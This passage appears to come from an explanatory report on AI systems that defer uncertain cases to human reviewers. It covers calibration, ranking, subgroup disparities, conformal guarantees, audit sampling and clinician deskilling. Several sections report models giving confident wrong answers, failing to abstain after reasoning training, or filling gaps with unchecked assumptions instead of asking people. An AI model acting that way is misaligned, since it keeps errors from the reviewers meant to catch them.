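Hemmer and colleagues attribute the improvements partly to *self-efficacy*, a person's belief in their ability to do a task. In their analysis, it accounts for most of the difference in satisfaction but much less of the difference in performance. The informed group got 3.4 more pictures right in every 20, and self-efficacy accounts for about half a picture of that gain. Even that contribution could run the other way, because participants rated their ability after the task, when sorting 20 easy pictures could have made them feel capable.

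For the same reason, the higher satisfaction may not carry over to a system that defers based only on the AI's confidence. Such a system gives people the cases the AI is unsure about, and if they also find those cases hard, they may feel less capable.

### Why the results differ

The results of the two experiments with photographs conflict less than they appear to. With roughly 65 people in each of Hemmer's groups, the margin of error on the 0.8-point difference is about 4 points either way, so an effect as large as the 3.5 points Bondi and colleagues measured could easily have gone undetected. Bondi's design was also more sensitive, because each participant saw all four kinds of message.

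The message also differed. Hemmer's participants learned at the start that the AI would pass some pictures on, so they had the same information for every picture they labelled. Bondi's participants saw the notice only on some pictures, so it served as a warning about those particular pictures.

The clinical result is harder to explain. Expertise alone probably doesn't account for it, since the notice helped both of Bondi's wildlife specialists, and the clinicians with experience of decision support tools were barely affected. A more likely explanation is that the AI withheld only some of its three predictions for each patient, so the remaining scores could have drawn attention away from the missing one. The wildlife task had a single yes-or-no question per picture, which left no other AI prediction to rely on after a deferral.

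The studies also measured different things. Bondi and colleagues analysed overall accuracy and did not separate missed animals from false alarms. If the notice had made people more reluctant to report an animal, they would have missed more animals and raised fewer false alarms, and these changes could have largely cancelled out in that measure. In the clinical data, diagnostic accuracy with deferral was within a percentage point of accuracy without AI, even though the balance of errors had shifted.

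### Whether to mention the deferral

Hiding the deferral from reviewers is seldom practical. If a queue contains only deferred cases, reviewers will soon realize it. Deferred cases can go unnoticed only if they are mixed with others, and even then reviewers will recognize them if the space where a score normally appears is blank.

Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues (2023), in *Know What Not To Know*, asked 108 people to decide whether short phrases described a laptop or a jacket, with suggestions supposedly from software. For the ambiguous phrases, one group got correct suggestions, another got wrong ones, and a third saw that the software had abstained. All three groups rated the software about equally competent and trustworthy, so abstaining did not appear to make it look incompetent. But the participants never learned how often the software was right, and it abstained only on phrases that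 people also found ambiguous.

The designer of a tool that makes several predictions at once could withhold all of them whenever one is unreliable. This would remove the scores that may have distracted the clinicians, but it would also remove useful ones. On conditions with reliable predictions, clinicians in the deferral group made the right treatment decision 83% of the time, up from 76% without AI. None of these experiments compared withholding every prediction with withholding only the unreliable ones.

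### Whether to show the uncertain prediction

A right prediction helps and a wrong one misleads, so the choice depends on how often the AI would be right in the queue. Call that share q. Showing the prediction raises average accuracy when

q × gain from a right prediction > (1 − q) × loss from a wrong one

Given Bondi's figures of 5.1 and 8.7 points, showing the AI's predictions would help only if the AI were right on more than 63% of deferred cases. It was right on 57.7% of the cases its rule deferred from the full collection, so hiding the predictions was the better choice there.

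In the laptop and jacket experiment, people labelled 69% of the ambiguous phrases correctly when the software abstained, 76% with correct suggestions and 42% with wrong ones. Correct suggestions therefore raised accuracy by 7 points and wrong ones lowered it by 27, so showing suggestions would improve accuracy overall only if the AI were right on more than 79% of such phrases. The 7-point gain could be due to chance, in which case the threshold would be higher. About half the participants who got suggestions said they hadn't been influenced by them, so Papenmeier and colleagues doubt that people notice the effect. A warning to treat uncertain predictions with care may therefore not be enough.

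Many deferral queues would clear these thresholds. In the worked example with 100,000 cases, the AI's prediction is correct in about 93% of the cases it defers. But if reviewers rarely overturn correct answers anyway, seeing a correct prediction can't improve their accuracy much, while seeing a wrong one can still keep them from correcting the error. The queue is meant to catch the 7% that are wrong, and those cases count for little in average accuracy. The benefit may be small in any case, since showing people the uncertain predictions added little in a fact-checking trial.

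The choice need not be the same for every case, as in the chest X-ray system by Sun and colleagues.

### Whether to give a reason

None of these experiments gave people a reason for each deferral. Both Hemmer's and Papenmeier's groups propose testing this next.

Only some of the reasons an AI gives for deferring reveal what it would have answered. A reviewer who reads "the image is blurred" or "this scanner is new to the system" learns what to be careful about without being steered towards either answer. "The X-ray suggests pneumonia but the blood tests don't" is more useful to a doctor, but it reveals part of the prediction and probably brings back some of the anchoring. Displaying a score of 55 out of 100 does the same, because the score still favours one answer.

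Giving a reason for the deferral could also keep clinicians from taking it as good news, as they seem to have done. The message "pneumonia not assessed, still possible" is harder to misread that way than "the model defers to you". The designer could also state how many patients with the same kind of deferral turned out to have the disease. That figure would need regular updates, because a change in the deferral rule or in the patients would make it wrong.

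## Errors the AI makes with high confidence

Reviewers can't correct errors in cases the AI doesn't pass to them. The number of such errors depends on how far the second premise of the argument for deferral holds, that the AI's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. This premise can be partly true. The AI's confidence may usefully rank cases by how likely it is to be right but still be far too high, or it may match the AI's accuracy on average but not show which answers are wrong.

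### Calibration and ranking

An AI has good *calibration* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 90% of the answers it gives at 90% confidence are right. It has good *ranking* if its right answers tend to have higher confidence than its wrong ones. The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking scores 1, and one no better than chance scores 0.5.

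The three invented systems below each get 1,000 of 100,000 cases wrong, and each defers the 10,000 cases in which it has least confidence.

| | Confidence in kept cases | Accuracy on kept cases | Confidence in deferred cases | Accuracy on deferred cases | Capture rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration only | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 10% |
| Ranking only | 99.9% | 99.67% | 99% | 93% | 70% |
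| Both | 99.67% | 99.67% | 93% | 93% | 70% |

The system with calibration but no ranking assigns every case the same confidence, so it has to defer cases at random. The system with ranking but no calibration overstates its confidence in every case, yet it defers exactly the same cases as the system with both (each has an AUROC of about 0.80). At a fixed coverage, the capture rate therefore depends only on ranking.

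Calibration matters when the deferral rule uses a fixed threshold. If the AI keeps every case where its confidence is 95% or above, the system with both properties still defers its 10,000 cases. The confidence of the system with ranking only never drops below 99%, so it defers nothing and all 1,000 errors go unreviewed.

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model's forecasts of its own success were useful for ranking problems but very poorly calibrated. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra picked open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, then tried to settle them. For the 87 conjectures left after an audit, its average forecast was 62%, but it settled only nine, or 10%. The forecasts ranked the conjectures with an AUROC of 0.71. The model settled four of the 17 conjectures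 it had given at least a 75% chance, and five of the other 70.

Nine successes are too few to estimate the AUROC precisely, and the forecasts were made before the work, so they don't measure confidence in a finished answer. Still, the ranking would have helped a mathematician with time for only 17 conjectures choose which to work on, whereas accepting every forecast above 50% would have meant accepting nearly all of them.

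### What perfect calibration leaves behind

In the worked example, the AI keeps 90,000 cases at an average confidence of 99.67%. If it is perfectly calibrated, about 300 of those answers are wrong, but calibration doesn't identify which ones.

If the confidence stays the same but the true accuracy on the kept cases is 99%, those cases contain 900 errors instead of 300. Reviewers still receive the same 10,000 cases with the same 700 errors, so they can't tell the difference from their queue. But the capture rate drops from 70% to 44% (700 of 1,600). If reviewers catch 80% of the errors they see, deferral now corrects 35% of all errors instead of 56%. Full review would do better if reviewers caught more than 35% of all errors.

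Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure how far real systems fall short of a perfect ranking. With a perfect ranking, an AI that is right 99% of the time could keep 99,000 of 100,000 cases without a single error and defer only the 1,000 it would get wrong. They trace the shortfall to five sources:

- cases that the available information can't settle
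- a model too simple for the task
- poor ranking
- too few test cases to set and check the threshold accurately
- imperfect training or a change in conditions

Better software can't remove the first source of error, because no confidence score can distinguish a sick patient from a healthy one if their scans look the same. With a score that ranked cases well by uncertainty, the AI would at least defer both, provided the review queue had room.

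### Where confident errors come from

Unfamiliar cases are one cause of confident errors. An image classifier usually has to divide 100% of its probability among a fixed list of answers, and it may give nearly all of it to one answer even if the right one isn't on the list. Language models have no such list, but they can be just as sure about things they have never encountered. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) asked models about items added to the video game Minecraft after the cut-off date of the documents the models could search. One question was how many armour points copper horse armour provides (the answer is 4). Qwen3 32B replied that the item did not exist, so it provided 0 points, while Llama 3.3 70B, working without the documents, answered 8.

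Conditions can also change after deployment. Rabanser and Papernot tested a cancer detection system on images from a different hospital system, and an object recognition system on increasingly distorted photographs. The larger the change, the further accuracy on the cases the AI kept fell below the ideal. Deferring the least confident cases no longer left the AI with mainly easy ones, so a stricter threshold helped less even though there were more errors to catch.

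Wang and Rachev's queue rule defers more cases after such a change, but it is always given the time when the change began. A hospital might not know that a software update has changed the images from one of its scanners.

Consistent mistakes in the training labels teach the AI the wrong answer, while random ones give it conflicting examples and tend to make it less sure. If radiologists always record a certain kind of faint tumour as normal, software trained on those records may clear such tumours with high confidence. A calibration test that uses the same records would then count the software's errors as correct answers.

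When an AI has few training examples of a condition, it tends to be less sure of those cases and defers them, which often limits the harm. This happened with collapsed lungs in the study by Pesenti and colleagues. An uneven collection of examples is more dangerous if it lets the AI learn a shortcut. Doctors usually treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so an AI can learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid. It will then be wrong, and possibly confident, about patients who have fluid but no tube, whose condition may still be undiagnosed.

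### Groups that deferral leaves behind

The chest tube example comes from *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), an early study of how deferral affects different groups. They used five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text, each with a misleading shortcut. In all five, deferring more cases raised average accuracy on the cases the AI kept. For the group with the lowest accuracy, results ranged from slow improvement to decline.

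On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, cutting coverage from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. On a task of identifying hair colour in celebrity photographs, accuracy for the worst group fell as the system deferred more.

Jones and colleagues explain this with the *margin*, which equals the AI's confidence when its answer is right and the negative of that confidence when its answer is wrong. Confidence starts at zero, which means a coin toss. Deferral removes the answers with margins near zero and keeps those with large positive or negative margins. If most of a group's margins are positive, the remaining answers are mostly right. If the AI has learned a shortcut that fails for the group, most of the group's margins may be negative, and deferral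 then leaves mostly confident errors.

In this invented example, each group's margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the AI defers cases with confidence below 1.

| | Average margin | Accuracy on all cases | Share kept | Accuracy on kept cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 1 | 84% | 52% | 96% |
| Smaller group | −0.25 | 40% | 33% | 32% |

If the larger group makes up nearly all the caseload, overall accuracy on the cases the AI keeps rises, which hides the decline in the smaller group.

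When Jones and colleagues trained the AI to do about equally well on every group before adding deferral, deferral improved accuracy for all of them. That training requires a record of who belongs to which group, and an organisation may not have one, or may not know which groups matter.

Later theory links subgroup gaps to the wider problem of predicting errors. *Multicalibration* requires a model's confidence to match its accuracy within many subgroups as well as overall. According to Rabanser and Papernot, Gollakota and colleagues showed in 2025 that a strong form of multicalibration is equivalent to a model being able to predict its own errors accurately. If a second model can predict the AI's errors better than the AI's own confidence does, that confidence must be wrong on some identifiable set of cases.

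### How well language models state their confidence

A developer can get a confidence score from a language model in at least three ways: by reading the probabilities the model assigns to its words, by asking it to state its confidence as a percentage, or by running the same question several times and counting how often the answers agree. Companies often withhold the internal probabilities of their best models, so most recent tests use stated confidence. Internal probabilities aren't necessarily better, because training on human ratings can distort them.

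ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103. Guessing at random and stating 25% every time would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 and gave nearly all its answers at either about 25% or above 80%.

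Newer models have replaced these. The Brier score also reflects accuracy and ranking as well as calibration, so it can't show by itself whether a deferral rule would work.

Calibration improved quickly in 2026 on at least one task, telling AI-made portraits from photographs. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that most of the models tested in June were overconfident, by up to 29 percentage points. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy, and Claude Fable 5 was underconfident by 5.7 points. Confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better than in June, but still only modestly.

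Good calibration on one task doesn't guarantee it on another. The same generation of OpenAI models that did so well on portraits overestimated its chances with the geometry conjectures by about 50 points. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports a chart-reading quiz in which GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of 97.9% and got 97.1% of the answers right, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 97.8% and got 84.3% right. Because the two stated almost the same confidence, nobody could have told from those figures which model needed more checking.

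The most useful figure for deferral is the share of answers that are wrong but given with high confidence. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports this share for the harder task of naming the author of a story, paper, online comment or peer review.

| | Right answers | Average stated confidence | Wrong answers at 80% confidence or more, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 16.9% | 14.9% | 0.4% |
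| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.9% | 13.9% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 16.7% | 23.0% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 14.8% | 22.3% | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5% | 43% | 5.1% |

Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon were almost equally accurate. But if each had sent only its answers below 80% confidence to human reviewers, Gemini 4 Carbon would have let through about eight times as many errors as Claude Opus 5.5.

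### What training does to confidence

Developers commonly train reasoning models on mathematics and programming problems and reward them for right answers. The reward doesn't depend on the model's confidence, so training penalizes a confident wrong answer no more than a wrong guess. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) followed a small model, Qwen3-8B, through this kind of training. Its accuracy improved, but its average confidence also rose, and a measure of overconfidence increased from 0.312 to 0.362.

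*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) notes that confidently wrong answers pass the deferral filters meant to catch them. It proposes training a separate readout of the model's confidence alongside the answers, which improved accuracy and calibration on mathematics and code.

Similar training can also make models less likely to abstain when a question has no definite answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on such questions, including some that were missing a key fact. Two models with extra reasoning training abstained 24% less often on average than the versions without it. Their reasoning sometimes expressed doubt, but they still gave a definite answer.

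Those models are now old, but newer studies of openly available models found the same weakness. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models. The reasoning models were worse at abstaining than at answering, while the ordinary versions were better at abstaining. The reasoning models detected that something was missing within about the first quarter of their written reasoning, but then carried on. Rewarding four small models for stopping at that point improved correct abstention by 14.7% on average and shortened the reasoning by 44%.

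In the Minecraft test by Thakur and colleagues, when models had no documents to search, switching on reasoning lowered the rate of correct abstention in eight of 13 models, by an average of 14 percentage points. In many of the cases where a model stopped abstaining, it denied that the item existed. Counting these denials as abstentions changes the result, but they shouldn't count for deferral, because a model that gives such an answer won't pass the question to anyone. Neither larger nor newer models were reliably better at abstaining.

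A single search for relevant documents raised correct abstention in 38 of 40 model set-ups. Letting the model search up to twice more lowered it again in 30 of them and hardly changed accuracy on answerable questions.

The strongest commercial models have made clear progress on factual questions. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that leading models scored only slightly above zero on a test that subtracts wrong answers from right ones and doesn't penalise abstaining. Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54 on the harder version that followed in October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Of the questions it doesn't answer fully correctly, it gets only 11% wrong and abstains or answers in part on the rest. These two figures imply that it gets about 59% of all questions right and 5% wrong.

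Gemini 4 Argon does even better on the second measure, at 4%, but it was among the models with more confident errors when naming authors. A company therefore needs to test a model on the company's own cases, with the confidence signal it intends to use for deferral.

### Whether agents know when to ask

An AI agent working on a long task has to notice for itself, partway through, that it needs a person. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 programming and database tasks and removed, blurred or contradicted three to five pieces of information in each. The agent could ask a simulated human for help, but the human gave missing information only when asked about it specifically. The agent had to resolve every gap to complete a task properly.

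Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks when it had all the information from the start, and 39.3% when it had to decide what to ask. It found 61% of the gaps in the information, and 54% of its questions were relevant. The share of gaps found is similar to a capture rate, because the agent fills every gap it misses with an assumption that nobody checks. On the programming tasks, none of the four models tested found more than 37% of the gaps.

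Scores have since risen sharply. On the current leaderboard, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 77% and GPT-6 Astra 65%, compared with 38% for Claude Opus 4.6. These figures appear to be the share of tasks an agent solves in at least one of three attempts, so the success rate for a single attempt may well be lower.

Agents can also learn this skill through training. Scale AI scored agents on the relevance of their questions and the share of gaps they found, and reports that training raised this combined score by 28 points on database tasks and 17 on programming tasks. A model trained only on database tasks also asked better questions in programming, which suggests that it had learned something general about recognising gaps.

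In a small experiment, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents involve people when people have the advantage. *Who Takes the Lead?* describes a maze shared by a model and a person, where either could reach the target but only one could move each turn. Three strong models almost always made the move themselves when the person was no closer to the target, and turned to the person for about 80% of first moves when the person was closer. The choices of a weaker model, Command R, did not depend on who was closer. The human players were four of the researchers. The models could also see both positions on the map, whereas an agent that has misread its instructions has no comparable information about what it doesn't know.

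### Recalibration, ensembles and error predictors

*Recalibration* adjusts an AI's confidence scores to match its measured accuracy. The common method, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw scores by a constant before turning them into percentages. If the invented system with ranking gets 99.67% of its answers right at 99.9% confidence, recalibration lowers the 99.9% to 99.67%. A fixed confidence threshold then corresponds to measured accuracy again. But recalibration leaves the order of the cases almost unchanged, so at a given coverage the system defers nearly the same cases and catches nearly the same errors.

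Rabanser and Papernot confirmed this on photographs of 100 kinds of object. Temperature scaling improved calibration for all three networks they tried but hardly narrowed the gap to a perfect ranking. Grouping cases into a few broad confidence bands can make the ranking worse, because it erases the order within each band.

An *ensemble*, which averages the outputs of several separately trained networks, can change the order. If the networks disagree about a case, the average confidence for that case drops, even if each network gave its own answer high confidence. Ensembles of five networks narrowed the gap more than any other method in the same experiments. They also take several times as much computation to train and run, and they can't reveal an error that all the networks share. For example, if all five networks were trained on the same mislabelled tumours, they will probably all classify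 a patient with a similar tumour as healthy.

An error predictor is a second model that estimates, from the details of a case, whether the first model will get it wrong. It can use information that the first model's confidence doesn't reflect, such as the type of scanner. In the retina study by Raghu and colleagues, combining such predictions with predictions of human error worked better than using the simple uncertainty score. But the predictor needs examples of confident errors to learn from, and in the worked example, a random sample of 1,000 cases kept by the AI would contain only about three such errors.

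### What a conformal guarantee covers

*Conformal prediction* replaces the single answer with a set of possible answers, and guarantees that the set contains the right one at a chosen rate. For a 99% guarantee, the steps could be:

1. Collect a calibration set of 999 cases with known answers that the AI has not trained on.
2. Score each case as 1 minus the AI's confidence in the right answer, so that a high score means a bad miss.
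3. Sort the scores and take the 990th smallest as the cut-off.
4. For each new case, include every answer whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

The system can then keep the cases with exactly one answer in the set and defer the rest.

The guarantee holds even if the AI's confidence is unreliable. If the new case comes from the same source as the 999 others, its score is equally likely to fall at any of the 1,000 places in the sorted list, so it has at least a 99% chance of being within the cut-off. Unreliable confidence only makes the sets larger, which sends more cases to reviewers.

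However, the 99% is an average over all cases, including the deferred ones. Among 100,000 cases, about 1,000 sets may lack the right answer, and all of them could be single-answer sets. If the system keeps 90,000 cases, its error rate on them could be 1.1% rather than 1%. The average can also hide a high error rate in a small group. The guarantee still holds if the sets lack the right answer for 500 of 1,000 patients with a rare condition and for 500 of the other 99,000 patients.

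The method by Geifman and El-Yaniv avoids the first problem because it directly limits the error rate on the cases the AI keeps. But this limit is also an average over all those cases. An organisation can calibrate separately for each group of people if it can identify the groups and has enough labelled cases from each.

Both methods also assume that future cases resemble the calibration set. If a hospital changes scanners or a new disease appears, the 99% guarantee may no longer hold, but the system will keep producing sets or confidence scores as before. A new calibration set would restore the guarantee, but it has to include the kinds of cases the AI decides itself, and a hospital that builds one from its reviewers' decisions will have only deferred cases.

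## What is lost when routine cases go unreviewed, and how audits recover it

When the cases an AI keeps go unreviewed, nobody records the right answers, so the organisation can't tell how often the AI is wrong when it is confident. Reviewers never see the AI fail in those cases, and they get less practice on ordinary ones. The usual remedy is an *audit sample*, a random selection of kept cases that humans check.

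### The missing answers

Suppose reviewers in the worked example find all 700 AI errors among the 10,000 deferred cases but never see the other 90,000. From these records alone, the AI's overall error rate could be anywhere from 0.7%, if every answer it kept is right, to 90.7%, if every one is wrong. The main reason to think the true rate is far below 90.7% is the AI's confidence in the answers it kept, which is what needs checking. As *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out, an algorithm's assessment of its own accuracy can't fill this gap, because there are no known correct answers to compare it with.

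This is the *selective labels problem*. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) credits the term to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues. D'Amour encountered the problem while advising a lender that was exploring how machine learning could improve its decisions on very small loans and help it handle more of them. The lender had repayment records only for applicants its loan officers had approved. It could check whether approved applicants the software would have refused had defaulted, but not whether applicants the officers had refused would have repaid, so the software's error rate could only be narrowed to a range.

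For some cases that the AI decides without review, people eventually learn the right answer. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a bank may learn of a fraud only when the customer disputes the charge, and of a bad loan only months after approving it. This evidence is also one-sided. Leitão and colleagues note that a shop may discover that a purchase was fraudulent only if it lets the purchase go through. If the AI wrongly declines honest customers, the shop may never find out.

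In medicine, a similar problem is called *verification bias*. It arises when doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients whose first test was positive. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example with 500 patients:

| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Biopsy found disease | Estimated number with disease |
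|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cases of disease, or 91%. But only a tenth of the patients with normal scans had a biopsy. If the rest had the disease at the same rate, about 50 patients with normal scans were ill, and the scan detected only 57% of all cases. This error, called verification bias, used to be common in published research. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

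Selective deferral without an audit is an extreme version of this problem, because nobody checks any of the cases the AI keeps. All 700 known errors are in the deferred queue, so the capture rate appears to be 100%. Cronin and Vickers could correct their figure because some patients with normal scans had biopsies. Exact estimates in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) likewise depend on overlap, the assumption that every kind of case has some chance of getting a label.

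Missing answers also make the AI harder to improve. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) simulated a child protection hotline where the outcome was known only for reports that staff had chosen to investigate. Nearly all the methods tested performed worse than they did with complete records, and the drop was especially large for the learning-to-defer method of Madras and colleagues.

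A system that learns while it is running can stop itself from getting the evidence it needs. Suppose the AI is right 70% of the time at a certain confidence level, but the first five answers that experts check at that level all happen to be right, which has about a 17% chance of happening. If the system estimates its accuracy from those five answers alone, it will keep every later answer at that level, and no expert will check another. Saketos and colleagues say their system starts with a pessimistic estimate to avoid this trap.

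### How a failing system can look stable

As the earlier example of a fall in accuracy showed, errors in kept cases can triple without any change in the deferred queue. The queue can even seem to improve. Suppose a software update to a hospital's scanners makes the AI more confident about 2,000 scans that it would previously have deferred, without making it any more accurate. (These numbers are invented.)

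| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred cases | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| AI errors in deferred cases | 700 (7%) | 480 (6%) |
| AI errors in kept cases | 300 | 520 |
| All AI errors | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Capture rate | 70% | 48% |

The AI makes as many errors as before, but reviewers now see fewer than half of them. A manager who sees only the review queue will notice fewer deferrals and a lower error rate, and may wrongly conclude that the AI has improved.

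Organisations often monitor proxies for accuracy that can be measured without knowing the right answers, such as changes in the kinds of case that arrive. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of such methods, notes that stable inputs don't guarantee that a model is still correct. *Concept drift*, a change in how the inputs relate to the right answers, matters more, but only two of the sources in the review monitored it. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* reports that the common proxies correlate only weakly with loss of performance.

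Regular human checks can find problems that these measures miss. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a language model that grades written explanations of recommendations, with people labelling a fresh sample every week. During a large online trial, the model stayed within the range of human disagreement on every measure, so nothing triggered an alarm. But the weekly reviews repeatedly revealed kinds of failure that the scores alone would not have flagged, and the experts revised their guidelines in response to some of them.

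### Reviewers who see the AI only when it is unsure

In the worked example, the AI is wrong in 7% of the cases reviewers see, although its overall error rate is 1%. Reviewers may therefore think it less reliable than it is. They also never see its confident errors, so they can't learn which kinds of case produce them.

No study appears to have directly tested how selective deferral affects reviewers' view of the AI, so this concern is inferred from studies in which people saw the AI's confidence. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) found that just five examples with misleading confidence changed how people trusted a system, and that their mistrust spread from one type of question to others. Reviewers who often see the AI struggle might likewise start to doubt its confident answers. But confident wrong answers also lowered trust in that study, and under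 deferral reviewers don't see those answers.

People may also need help to notice that an AI's confidence is misleading. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), 76% of participants who had support in judging the AI's calibration recognised that it was underconfident, a significantly higher share than among those without support. When the AI was overconfident, participants with support trusted its predictions less.

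A reviewer's wrong impression of the AI may do no harm from day to day, because it doesn't change what happens to the cases the AI keeps. But it matters when managers ask staff whether the AI could safely keep more cases, or when a patient disputes an automated result. A doctor who has never seen the software confidently clear an obvious tumour may be too quick to dismiss the patient's complaint. Showing reviewers the errors that audits find would give them examples of such mistakes.

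### Practice on ordinary cases

The best-known evidence that doctors can lose skill after AI is introduced comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

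Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

But the centres were also much busier. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that heavier workloads could explain the decline. He also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months,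 and thinks they may just have changed their habits.

In the same study, doctors using AI found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found before AI was introduced. The software may not have fully made up for a loss of skill, or a change in patients or workload may have affected every examination. The average number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

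van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, prefer to call the change "skill reallocation". Doctors practise less of what a tool does reliably and turn their attention to other tasks, which is unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the tool is absent or wrong. They recommend regular periods of work with the AI switched off. In their published reply, Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as a way to generate hypotheses rather than reach firm conclusions.

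A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
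| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after AI than before. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any loss may be temporary. Recovery after stopping would not help a hospital that plans to keep using AI. The less experienced doctors had also been learning for well over a year between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss, and some did few examinations in the last phase.

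The rest of the evidence is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study, the Polish one. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues found that detection without AI did not decline, which an accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls reassuring. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that training with AI improved doctors' later colonoscopies, but it included only six doctors.

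None of this research applies directly to selective deferral. The colonoscopy software highlights polyps while the doctor examines every patient, so doctors may come to wait for its prompts. Under selective deferral, the software handles some patients alone and passes the rest to the doctor. If it gives no advice on the patients it passes on, the doctor has no prompts to wait for and keeps practising on hard cases.

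Doctors lose practice on ordinary cases. If ten doctors shared the work in the example, each would read 1,000 scans instead of 10,000. Trainees would start with scans that the software couldn't classify confidently, before they had seen many clear examples of health or disease. Experienced doctors might gradually lose their sense of what is normal, particularly under risk triage, which passes them healthy patients' scans only when those scans look suspicious. These effects are plausible, but the colonoscopy studies didn't measure them. Audits provide some ordinary cases, but 900 shared among ten doctors is only 90 each, so trainees would probably need a teaching collection as well.

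### How many cases to audit

Suppose a share p of the kept answers is wrong. The chance that n randomly chosen cases contain no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean audit, set this chance at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If an audit of n random cases finds no errors, the error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This is called the *rule of three*. A clean audit of 300 cases therefore shows that the rate is below about 1%, and showing that it is below about 0.1% takes 3,000 cases.

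In the worked example, 0.33% of kept answers are wrong, so an audit of 900 kept answers would contain three errors on average. An audit of 90 would contain none about 74% of the time, and finding none would show only that the error rate was below about 3.3%.

The number of errors in a 900-case audit also varies a lot by chance. Each error represents 100 among the 90,000 kept cases, so a difference of one or two changes the estimated total by 100 or 200. The table assumes that reviewers find every error in the audit.

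| Errors in the audit | Chance of this result | Estimated errors in all kept cases | Estimated capture rate |
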